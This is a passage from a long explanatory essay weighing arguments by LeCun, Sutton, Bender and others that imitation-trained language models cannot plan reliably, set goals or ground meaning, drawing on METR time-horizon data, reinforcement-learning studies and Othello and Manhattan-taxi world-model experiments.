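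This result is a good argument for closing the loop, because the improvement comes from letting the learner's own actions determine what it trains on. But DAgger closes only part of the loop, since an expert still has to supply the right action for every new situation. The method therefore can't help with a task that nobody can do, and it doesn't answer Richard Sutton's objection that imitation gives a system no goals of its own.

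During pretraining, a language model is in much the same position as the first driver, because it gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. Applying DAgger directly would take an enormous amount of writing, since people would have to write the correct continuation after each of the model's errors, on every subject it covers.

Training on checkable tasks avoids this, because a program takes the expert's place and scores the model's own attempts. An attempt earns full marks if the model corrects a slip and reaches the right answer, but zero if it leaves the slip uncorrected, so on balance the model learns to correct itself. LeCun's formula therefore describes a model fresh from pretraining much better than it describes the reasoning models of 2026.

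### METR's time horizons

If errors accumulated as the formula says, success would fall in a predictable way as tasks got longer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has data on this. Its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can usually check the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks first, and that an average of their successful times sets each task's length. AI agents then make several attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to every agent's results:

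p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. It measures the difficulty of the task rather than how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR's *Time horizon 1.1* (2026). Growth has since sped up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour.

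Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that a very simple rule fitted METR's early data. An agent seemed to have a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task, so that

p(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

This is LeCun's formula with human minutes in place of tokens, and h works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. The formula implies that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to reliable work. An agent with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 90% of the time only on tasks of up to about 4 hours, and 99% only on tasks up to 23 minutes.

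Even if this rule were exactly right, it would not show that the models are doomed. A one-hour horizon corresponds to a failure rate of about 1.1% per human minute, and a 27-hour horizon to about 0.04%. Each halving of the rate doubles the horizon, and recently the rate has halved every few months. LeCun is right that a model with a constant error rate will almost certainly fail at a long enough task, but the task length at which this happens has been growing quickly.

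### How well the half-life fits newer data

Toby Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a curve with one more adjustable number, k:

p(t) = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

A k of 1 gives the constant rate, and a k below 1 means the failure rate falls as tasks get longer. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, with little change as models improved. The table shows the difference this would make to an agent with a 27-hour horizon.

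| | Constant rate (k = 1) | Falling rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 99% success | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| Longest task at 90% success | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Success on a 54-hour task | 25% | 35% |
| Success on a 270-hour task | 0.1% | 6% |

Agents do better on very long tasks, and worse on short ones, than they would if errors accumulated steadily. The people in METR's data had an even lower k, about 0.37, so their success falls off more slowly still. But these curves are not very reliable at their ends. With a k of 0.37, a person with a 27-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks lasting about a second. Ord notes that the 99% horizon on Hamilton's curve is a twentieth of the one on METR's own curve, and that the data are not enough to tell which is right.

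A falling failure rate doesn't necessarily mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. METR's data come from tasks of different lengths, and the same pattern would appear if each task had its own constant failure rate, high for some and low for others. There is good evidence that tasks differ in this way. METR looked at how GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were a separate coin toss, only about one task in 32 would come out the same way six times in a row. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from particular things the model can't do, and less from accumulated bad luck.

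Two other findings point the same way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. At a constant failure rate of 1% per minute, success would drop from 98% to 74% over that range. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, where errors have had little time to build up. These failures are frequent enough to distort the fitted curve of success against task length. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Claude Opus 4.6, the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon nearly doubled, because the easy failures no longer flattened the curve.

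The horizons are imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that 12-hour estimate, which came from the older set of tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in the human times and found that a systematic error in them could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single figure, including the 27 hours.

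### Where errors go unnoticed

Results from ordinary work look much worse than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how the company's agents perform on its own research. They completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (2026). With a 27-hour horizon and a constant failure rate, they should complete about 93%. Success also varied widely by type of work, with the agents completing 79% of checks on training runs but failing 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

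*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these figures with extrapolations from METR's chart. For the same models at 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Naam takes this as proof that forecasts based on the chart are badly wrong. But the size of the gap depends partly on the choice of 80%. If a fifth of the tasks in a company's records were impossible as given, or needed information the agent didn't have, even a perfect agent could barely reach 80% at any task length. Critics have raised this possibility with Naam. It weakens the evidence from the ratios, but it would not explain why the agents do so much better at one kind of work than another.

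A likelier explanation for part of the gap is that METR's main tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, so an agent can often test its work and find its own mistakes. Much real work can't be tested this way. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the results of some tasks in METR's November update that depend on judgement. When the models were asked to design new evaluations of AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. LeCun's argument is strongest for work like this, because an agent that starts from a poor idea gets no failed test or error message and may go on building on that idea until a person reads the result.

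## The argument that imitating people gives neither goals nor knowledge

Richard Sutton's objection to GPT-style models would stand even if they never made a slip. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who won the 2024 Turing Award, thinks that a machine which learns by copying people gets neither goals nor knowledge from it. He gave his reasons in September 2025 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton*. Written as three premises and a conclusion, they are:

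1. A language model predicts what a person would say, not what will happen.
2. Predicting text is not a goal, and without a goal no answer is the right one.
3. Prior knowledge is a first estimate of some truth. Where there is no right answer, there is nothing for it to be knowledge of.
4. Imitation is therefore the wrong starting point for a system that is to learn from experience.

Patel disputed all four, first in the interview and then in a written reply, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*.

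### Predicting people and predicting events

Patel thinks a network could not predict trillions of tokens of text without building a model of the world. Sutton answers that copying people, who have such a model, doesn't give the network one of its own. He says a real model of the world would predict what happens after a given action.

The two kinds of prediction often coincide. Someone who writes that a bottle hit the concrete and "shattered" usually does so because bottles shatter on concrete, so a network that predicts the word has in effect predicted the event. The same goes for weather logs and laboratory notebooks. The two kinds differ where people are wrong. Many people have mistakenly written that old window panes are thicker at the bottom because glass slowly flows, and pretraining rewards the network for predicting that claim wherever the writer believed it.

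Patel also pointed out that a model, if asked, will say what it expects a user to reply. Sutton didn't count this as a prediction in any substantive sense, because the model will not change if the user replies differently. Patel answered that models do change course within a session, such as when a model notices that its approach to a maths problem is wrong and starts again. Sutton is right that the weights stay the same, but his objection would apply equally to any system with fixed weights, including one that had learned everything by trial and error and then stopped learning.

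His other, more fundamental reply is that a prediction should be about how the world responds to the model's action, and the next token is itself the model's action. Pretraining does include practice at predicting replies, since the network has to predict both sides of every conversation in its training text. But these are replies to what people said for their own reasons, rather than to the model's own output.

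### When a model takes its own words as evidence

That difference can cause a specific mistake, which *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) analyses. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model is trained on recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not how the expert knew.

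The model predicts the expert perfectly, and once the expert opens box 1, the prize must be there. The model then has to choose without the expert's information, and it picks box 1 at random. If it treats its own choice as it treated the expert's, it predicts with certainty that the prize is in box 1, although the true probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

Opening the box ends the delusion, but weaker evidence may not. Suppose a model trains on hospital records of infections, half of them bacterial and half viral. The doctors had seen a laboratory result that the records omit, and they prescribed antibiotics in 95% of the bacterial cases and 5% of the viral ones. The model now treats a new patient without a laboratory result and happens to prescribe antibiotics. The next day the patient is no better, which happens 20% of the time after the right treatment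 and 60% of the time after the wrong one. There are two ways to work out the probability of each cause θ, given the action a and the observation o:

own action as evidence: p(θ | a, o) ∝ p(θ) · p(a | θ) · p(o | θ, a)

own action as an intervention: p(θ | do(a), o) ∝ p(θ) · p(o | θ, a)

The first gives 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.2 for a bacterial infection and 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.6 for a viral one, so the model calculates an 86% chance of a bacterial infection and continues the antibiotics. The second leaves out the middle factor, because a prescription made without knowing which infection the patient has is not evidence about the patient. The chance of a bacterial infection is then 25%, so the model should change the treatment.

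Ortega and colleagues show that the second formula removes the delusion, though using it requires knowing what causes what. In their summary, a system can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves. The problem also disappears if the model sees everything the expert saw. Mathematics comes close to this, since a problem's statement contains everything the answer depends on. But a doctor's notes or a manager's emails leave out much of what the writer knew.

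Training on the model's own attempts helps for a related reason. The model prescribes without seeing the hidden laboratory result, so in records of its own prescriptions, antibiotics would no longer be correlated with bacterial infections. A model rewarded when patients recovered would learn to switch treatments after a patient had a bad day. Sutton's first premise is therefore a fair criticism of a model that has only learned from other people's actions, but a weaker criticism of one that has also practised and seen the results.

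### Goals and right answers

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, a definition Sutton likes. Patel suggested that a language model's goal is to predict the next token. Sutton replied that this isn't a goal because the tokens arrive whatever the model predicts, so predicting them changes nothing.

In the written reply, Patel calls imitation a form of reinforcement learning in which each episode lasts one token and the reward depends on how well the model predicted that token. The weight updates are similar, but Sutton's point is still correct for pretraining.

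But few people now use a model that has had only pretraining. Training on human feedback adds a score, although a "right" answer is then just one that people approve of. Training on checkable tasks adds a goal that the model can clearly fail to reach. When Patel mentioned the models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton accepted that in mathematics they can have the goal of finding a proof. So the second premise does not hold for the whole training process.

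The third premise is then much weaker, because the later stages make it possible to test what the model absorbed earlier against the truth. Similarly, a sailor who uses a copied sea chart can find out which parts are right, even though the monk who copied it had no way to check.

Patel's main point is that reinforcement learning needs such a chart. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long, and an untrained network picks each token at random from 50,000. Its chance of success is about one in 10^47, so it would never earn a reward and would have nothing to learn from. By contrast, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, an open Chinese model with 7 billion weights, solved about 10% of a set of olympiad-level problems on the first try before any reinforcement learning. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* lists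 good enough base models (models fresh from pretraining) among the reasons reinforcement learning for reasoning now works.

Sutton also supports this conclusion by arguing that no animal learns by supervised training. Nobody shows a baby which muscles to move. In Training Data's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview with Sutton and the co-founder of his company Oak Lab, he applies this even to school. A pupil who hears that the capital of France is Paris still has to discover which mouth movements produce the word. Patel had countered with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of Arctic seal hunting, which takes too many steps for anyone to work out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed with Henrich but considered such copying a small addition to trial and error, and thought that understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding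 a person.

How animals learn doesn't determine how machines must learn. Sutton himself says in Training Data that animal learning is a source of inspiration for AI, not a constraint on it.

### The Bitter Lesson

Patel asked why a system couldn't start from a language model and then learn from experience. Sutton answered that it could in principle, but that in practice starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly. This claim comes from his best-known essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which describes a pattern that recurs throughout 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first, but then progress levels off. A breakthrough later comes from the opposite approach, which applies ever more computing power to search and learning.

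The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same pattern appeared in Go about 20 years later. Sutton concludes that we want machines that "can discover like we can" rather than machines that contain what we have discovered.

Many people read the essay as an argument for building larger language models, which use enormous amounts of computing power. Sutton told Patel that these models are also a way of building in a great deal of human knowledge, and that he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. By 2026 he was saying that they were a positive example of the lesson while they could grow by taking in data from the internet, but became a negative one as that supply ran short.

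The historical cases support this less firmly than Sutton suggests. The knowledge that failed in chess was mostly written in by hand by researchers. In speech recognition, another of the essay's examples, the winning systems learned from huge sets of recordings of people, so Sutton is counting a case of learning from human data as a success. Go is a better case for him. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned partly from human games, and AlphaZero, which used none, was stronger. But Patel notes that AlphaGo was already superhuman, so human data didn't stop it from reaching that level. Patel also compares pretraining text to fossil fuel, a comparison he takes from a talk by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. Both will run out, but an economy could hardly have gone from water wheels to solar panels without fossil fuel in between.

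The disagreement has since narrowed. Sutton said in 2026 that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and Javed said that any amount of pretraining is fine as long as the model goes on learning afterwards. Patel expects that if language models reach general intelligence first, the successors they build will follow Sutton's vision. The remaining part of the fourth step is a forecast about which approach will reach its limit, and it depends on whether reinforcement learning can take a language model beyond what it learned from people.

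### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many tries at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on one try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 1% of tries will almost certainly fail on a single try, but has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256. They reasoned that if training on checkable tasks adds abilities, a model should afterwards solve problems that it couldn't solve before even with hundreds of tries. They compared models of 7 to 32 billion weights before and after such training on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, allowing up to 1,024 tries per problem.

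The trained models did much better with one try, but with many tries the untrained models usually caught up and often overtook them. The table shows the share of problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved as training went on. The olympiad problems resemble those it trained on, and MATH500 is a separate, easier set of 500 problems.

| Training steps | Olympiad, 1 try | Olympiad, 256 tries | MATH500, 1 try | MATH500, 256 tries |
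|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, the model solved 23 at least once before the training and 19 after it, all of them among the original 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already find, but can leave it unable to find some of the others it could find before.

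Some correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. The researchers therefore read the working on the hardest problems that the untrained model had solved. In five of the six clear cases, at least one attempt was sound. Results were similar in programming, where lucky guesses are unlikely because a program has to pass every test.

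The results are more mixed than the conclusion suggests. Yue and colleagues compared six versions of the training algorithm, and on MATH500 all six trained models finished slightly above the untrained one, even with 256 tries. The margins were one to six problems out of 500, which is closer to a tie than a gain, but not a loss. In one batch of programming problems, the trained model also solved a problem that the original had missed. The experiments were small, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would change the picture. They also note that their models wrote one answer and got one score, with no chance to act, see what happened and try again. Agents in 2026 can do this during training.

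Distillation, in which a small model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, did extend what the small model could solve, however many tries it was given. This is surprising for Sutton's side of the argument, because in these experiments imitation added abilities and trial and error mostly didn't. Yue and colleagues suggest that trial and error added little because a model earns rewards only for answers it already sometimes produces, and almost anything very different from its usual answers is nonsense and scores zero.

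*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite view from Yue and colleagues. A curriculum is a planned order of problems, usually from easy to hard, and an example shows why the order could matter. Suppose a solution needs five steps, and the untrained model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will solve the whole problem on average once in 100,000 tries, so 256 tries will almost always fail and training on that problem alone will have nothing to reward. If training on easier problems first raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model will solve the hard problem 59% of the time. So even if every step was "already present" in the untrained model, the full solution was out of practical reach.

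Charlie O'Neill of Baseten, which trains and runs models, described something similar in a conversation with Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. According to Zhang (张), in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese press report on the conversation, O'Neill said that success on a single task can jump from 0.5% to 90% during reinforcement learning. That is a very large change for anyone who wants the task done, but by Yue and colleagues' measure it would usually not count as a new ability, because a model that succeeds 0.5% of the time has a 72% chance of at least one success in 256 tries.

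The same report also supports the other side. Millidge attributed about 80% of the progress towards the final model to an earlier stage, which trains the model on large amounts of machine-written reasoning. Schulman said that reinforcement learning reduces variety, so models writing stories keep reusing the same themes and names.

### The proofs of 2026

In 2026 these models settled several questions that no person had settled, which they should not be able to do if they could only bring out what people had put in. Ord's *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* describes the early ones: proofs of minor conjectures at the start of the year, a disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May, and ten proofs from OpenAI in August. The unit distance conjecture proposed a limit on how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Its disproof is especially hard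 to reconcile with the idea that a model says what people would say, since a conjecture is a statement that people think is probably true.

AI then helped solve much more famous problems. In September, OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) describes how Alpöge found it with the company's model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

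Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem concerns two numbers calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. The work needed to calculate the determinant grows manageably with the size of the table. The proofs show that no method using only additions and multiplications can keep the work manageable for the permanent.

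People contributed to some of these results. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until Claude got ahead of him near the end. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted its method for Navier–Stokes after hearing of unpublished work by him and Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, a central idea in that proof came from people. Even so, no training data contained a proof of any of these results, so the claim that GPT-style models can't go beyond their sources is false.

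Sutton could accept this and still defend much of the argument. In a Singapore lecture reported in NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he said that language models can't generate new knowledge through experience, but he counted AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 Mathematical Olympiad, as progress in learning from experience. He could say the same of the 2026 proofs, in which models tried things and a checker showed what worked. But those models had started by imitating people, so the proofs are much better evidence against the argument's conclusion that imitation is the wrong place to start than against the claim that imitation by itself isn't enough.

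The proofs also don't show whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they did about 100 years of continuous work on one problem. That allows for an enormous number of tries, and a model without reinforcement learning might conceivably have succeeded with enough of them.

### Who asks the questions

People had posed all three problems long before a model solved them. Toby Ord argues that posing them is a large part of the work. If a theorem takes 200 bits of information to state, 199 of them specify the question and only one gives the answer. A machine could not find the good questions by trying them all. Ord calculates that there are more possible statements the length of one line in a journal than particles in the observable universe. Even a machine that proved each true statement in a microsecond would not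 reach the unit distance problem before the stars burned out.

Ord ranks the opening of new fields higher still. Before the seventeenth century nobody had the concepts to ask about expected values or independent events. Someone could have explained the main ideas behind curved, fractal and higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, yet they took another two thousand years to appear. Patel's summary of Sutton's position includes a similar claim, that a language model trained on text from 1900 would not come up with relativity.

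Ord wrote in August, before the three famous proofs, which weaken the argument a little but don't answer it. Writing millions of lines of proof requires choosing a great many intermediate statements to prove, and each choice amounts to asking a small, good question. But a model can judge an intermediate statement by whether it helps to reach the target, and a new field has no target. For the same reason, Ord notes, nobody has a reliable score for training a model to ask good questions. Ord says there is very little evidence either way about whether AI can do this, and adds that AI may take over this work too, perhaps very quickly.

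Schulman sees a related weakness in everyday use. He told Patel that each new model amazes people, and some declare that AGI has arrived, but after a month or so it "starts to feel dumb". In his view, research runs into the areas where models have worse judgement than people or can't check their own work well enough, so a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make that person 100 times as productive. Zhang reports that Schulman expects deciding what we want to be the last job left to people, and that companies need large teams for the later stages of training because people must judge how a model should behave in countless situations. This fits Sutton's complaint about goals, since people supply the goals in present training. Schulman isn't sceptical about the methods, though. Zhang also reports that he thinks AI may surpass the best human experts at all mental work done on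 a computer within three or four years.

### Mathematics and the empirical world

When Patel raised the olympiad medals, Sutton distinguished mathematics, where the consequences of assumptions can be computed, from the empirical world, where a learner has to discover them by observation. He was more precise in 2026, saying that the rules of Go determine the position after each move and that Lean determines what remains to be proved after each step. A robot or a business has no such rules to rely on, so a system would have to learn a model of its surroundings and then plan with it. Sutton said that AI had no examples of this yet, though he allowed that someone might find a counterexample. Javed limited the claim to models built on concepts that the system has discovered itself.

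The Navier–Stokes result illustrates Sutton's point. The theorem is about equations that treat a fluid as continuous, whereas real water consists of molecules and does not reach infinite speed. A model could derive everything that follows from the equations and still not know how viscous a new lubricant is at 80 °C, because someone has to measure that.

Some empirical questions are also easy to check, though. For example, a coding agent can run a program to find out whether it crashes under heavy use. Such tests are fast and cheap, and they give much the same result each time, whereas a trial of a new drug may take years and still leave doubt. Training on checkable tasks should therefore work well for a large class of empirical questions about what happens inside computers, and less well as observations take longer and cost more.

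Sonya Huang, who interviewed Sutton and Javed, pointed out that many newer self-driving companies train their systems mainly in simulation and then adjust them for real roads, apparently with success. Javed replied that engineers had to build the simulator, find where it differed from the road and correct it, probably several times. The system therefore learns what people have put into the simulator, while people do much of the learning about the real world.

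## The argument that language is not enough without the physical world

If people do much of the learning about the real world, a model trained on their writing gets that learning second-hand. Many sceptics think this is not enough, but they make three different claims that are easily confused. Some say that words have no meaning for a system with no link to the things the words stand for. LeCun says that text carries too little information about the physical world. Others say that a mind can understand the world only by acting in it through a body. Each claim needs its own evidence, because giving a model a camera might address the first but not the third.

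### Words and the things they stand for

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem using the example of someone trying to learn Chinese, as a first language, from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more characters. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) recounts that Harnad compared this to a merry-go-round. The argument is that a symbol defined only by other symbols has no meaning of its own, and a program that handles only symbols has nothing else to define them by, so any meaning in its output must come from its readers. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) repeats Harnad's phrase that such meaning is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

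In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in a thought experiment. Two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the speakers. It handles small talk well, but then a bear attacks the remaining speaker, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. Bender and Koller predict that the octopus can't help, because it has never come across a bear or a stick. In their view, meaning connects language to what the speaker intends, which usually concerns something outside language, and that connection can't be learned from the messages alone.

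The argument has not held up as a prediction of how language models behave. Today's models give sensible advice about bears and sticks because people have written a great deal about both, whereas the octopus had only one pair of correspondents to learn from. Bender and Koller could reply that a useful answer is still only a string of words and that the model means nothing by it. They may be right, but that is a claim about what meaning is, and it gives no reason to expect that models will remain unable to do any particular task.

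Harnad's conclusion was also milder than the dictionary example suggests. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that he was criticizing symbolic AI, in which programs apply explicit rules to symbols, and that he hoped to solve the problem by combining such programs with neural networks. A basic set of words would get its meaning from perception, and the rest could then follow "by symbol composition alone" (quoted in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, 2023). For example, someone who has seen horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description. A model trained on pictures as well as text is in much the same position, so on Harnad's account the leading models of 2026 already have some of the grounding he asked for, at least for things a camera can show.

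### A four-year-old's data and a model's

LeCun told an audience in April 2026 that AI systems "fool us into thinking they are smart because they manipulate language", but are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). His claim doesn't depend on any theory of meaning. As evidence, he points out that AI can pass the bar exam and prove theorems, but no robot can clear a dinner table the way any ten-year-old can.

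He blames this partly on the data. The slides for the lecture, LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, compare the text used to train a large model with what a child has seen by the age of four:

text: 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 0.9 × 10^14 bytes

sight: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes per second ≈ 1.15 × 10^14 bytes

LeCun argues that a small child has already taken in more data than the largest language models, and that human-level AI will need data from the real world. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves together have about 2 million fibres, and LeCun assumes that each carries about one byte per second. A person reading nine hours a day would need 400,000 years to read all the text used to train the models.

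But the two totals are almost the same, so the calculation doesn't show that models are short of data. It supports LeCun's conclusion only if a byte of visual data is more useful for learning about the world than a byte of text.

One reason to doubt this is that most of what we see barely changes from one moment to the next. If the visual stream could be compressed 100 to 1 without losing anything useful, and text only 8 to 1, the text would come to about 11 trillion bytes and the child's visual data to about 1.2 trillion. The model would then have roughly ten times as much data as the child. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun agrees that video is redundant but sees this as an advantage, since the redundancy reflects how the world works. He has a point, because a learner can find patterns only in partly predictable data. Pure static,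 for example, can't be compressed at all, and a learner would get nothing from it. The number of bytes, before or after compression, is therefore a poor measure of how much a learner can get from a stream.

People who are blind from birth receive none of the 10^14 bytes of visual data that LeCun counts, yet they are as capable of general intelligence as anyone else. Their example shows that this data isn't necessary for general intelligence. It doesn't show that language alone would be enough, because they still have touch, hearing and movement.

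V-JEPA 2, a video model from LeCun's former team at Meta, was trained on a million hours of video, more than 60 times the hours a four-year-old has been awake. The model is useful, and LeCun says that models of this kind can detect physically impossible events in video, but its general ability is nowhere near a four-year-old's. The main obstacle therefore can't be the amount of visual data, and the explanation must lie in how children learn or in what they do besides watching.

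Text also contains knowledge that is very hard to get from sight. A model trained on physics textbooks gets Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism in a few pages. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, notes that humanity took tens of thousands of years to get from images on the retina to those equations, and says he has seen nothing like that process in current deep learning.

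### What a network can learn from sequences alone

Whether text is enough also depends on what a network learns from it. A network might predict the next token from a long list of surface correlations, or it might build an internal model of what produced the tokens. Researchers can't easily tell which with ordinary language, so they have used small worlds whose exact state they know.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT model on 20 million games of Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip the discs they trap. The moves were random but legal. Each game was a list of the squares played, with one token per square and no picture of the board or rules. On new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It hadn't simply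 memorised games, because a version trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

To look for a board inside the network, Li and colleagues used probes, which are small separate programs trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. The best probe misread the state of 1.7% of squares, against about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The researchers then changed the internal numbers so that the probe would read one disc as the other colour, and checked whether the model's predictions matched the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions differed from those legal moves by an average of 0.12 moves with the edit and 2.68 without it. The edit worked even for positions that could never occur in a real game. The model was therefore using its internal board to choose moves,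 which the probes alone could not have shown.

Later work strengthened the finding. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the first study's simplest probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white, whereas the network records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models and recovered the layout of the board with up to 99% accuracy.

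The best-known evidence on the other side comes from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), by Vafa, Chen and colleagues. They turned taxi journeys through Manhattan into lists of directions, such as "north, east, north-west", and trained models to predict the next turn. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model trained on shortest routes and another on random ones. Given new pairs of start and destination, both produced valid routes about 99% of the time, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible.

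The researchers then replaced some of each model's turns with other legal turns, as if the driver had met a roadblock. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Model trained on random wandering | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

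The shortest routes in the training data average nearly 40 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of routes will include one. About a third of the first model's routes failed, which suggests that a single unexpected turn was usually enough to cause failure. Like the imitation-trained car at the edge of the road, the model had no training data showing how to continue from a bad position. The model trained on wandering routes had many examples of unusual positions in its data and handled detours far better.

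But when Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map implied by the wandering model's routes, they got a tangle of impossible streets and flyovers. They concluded that even this model was far from recovering the real map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas disagree in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), after looking inside the same kind of model. They could identify 99.6% of the intersections from its internal numbers with at least 90% accuracy. When they made the model represent the taxi at a given intersection and fed in a legal turn, the correct next intersection became the most active for 77% of streets. They also found an internal representation of the direction to the destination.

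According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model has a good map but makes mistakes when it loses track of the taxi's position. In the test that produced the tangled map, the start and destination were a median of 32 moves apart, while the training journeys started only 9 moves from their destinations. Far from the destination and late in a long trip, the signal for the taxi's current position weakens, and the signal for a wrong intersection can override it. Strengthening the correct signal removed most of the illegal moves. This is a good answer to the claim that the wandering model has no coherent map. However, Beckmann and colleagues didn't study the shortest-route model in the same detail, and its collapse after one wrong turn still needs an explanation.

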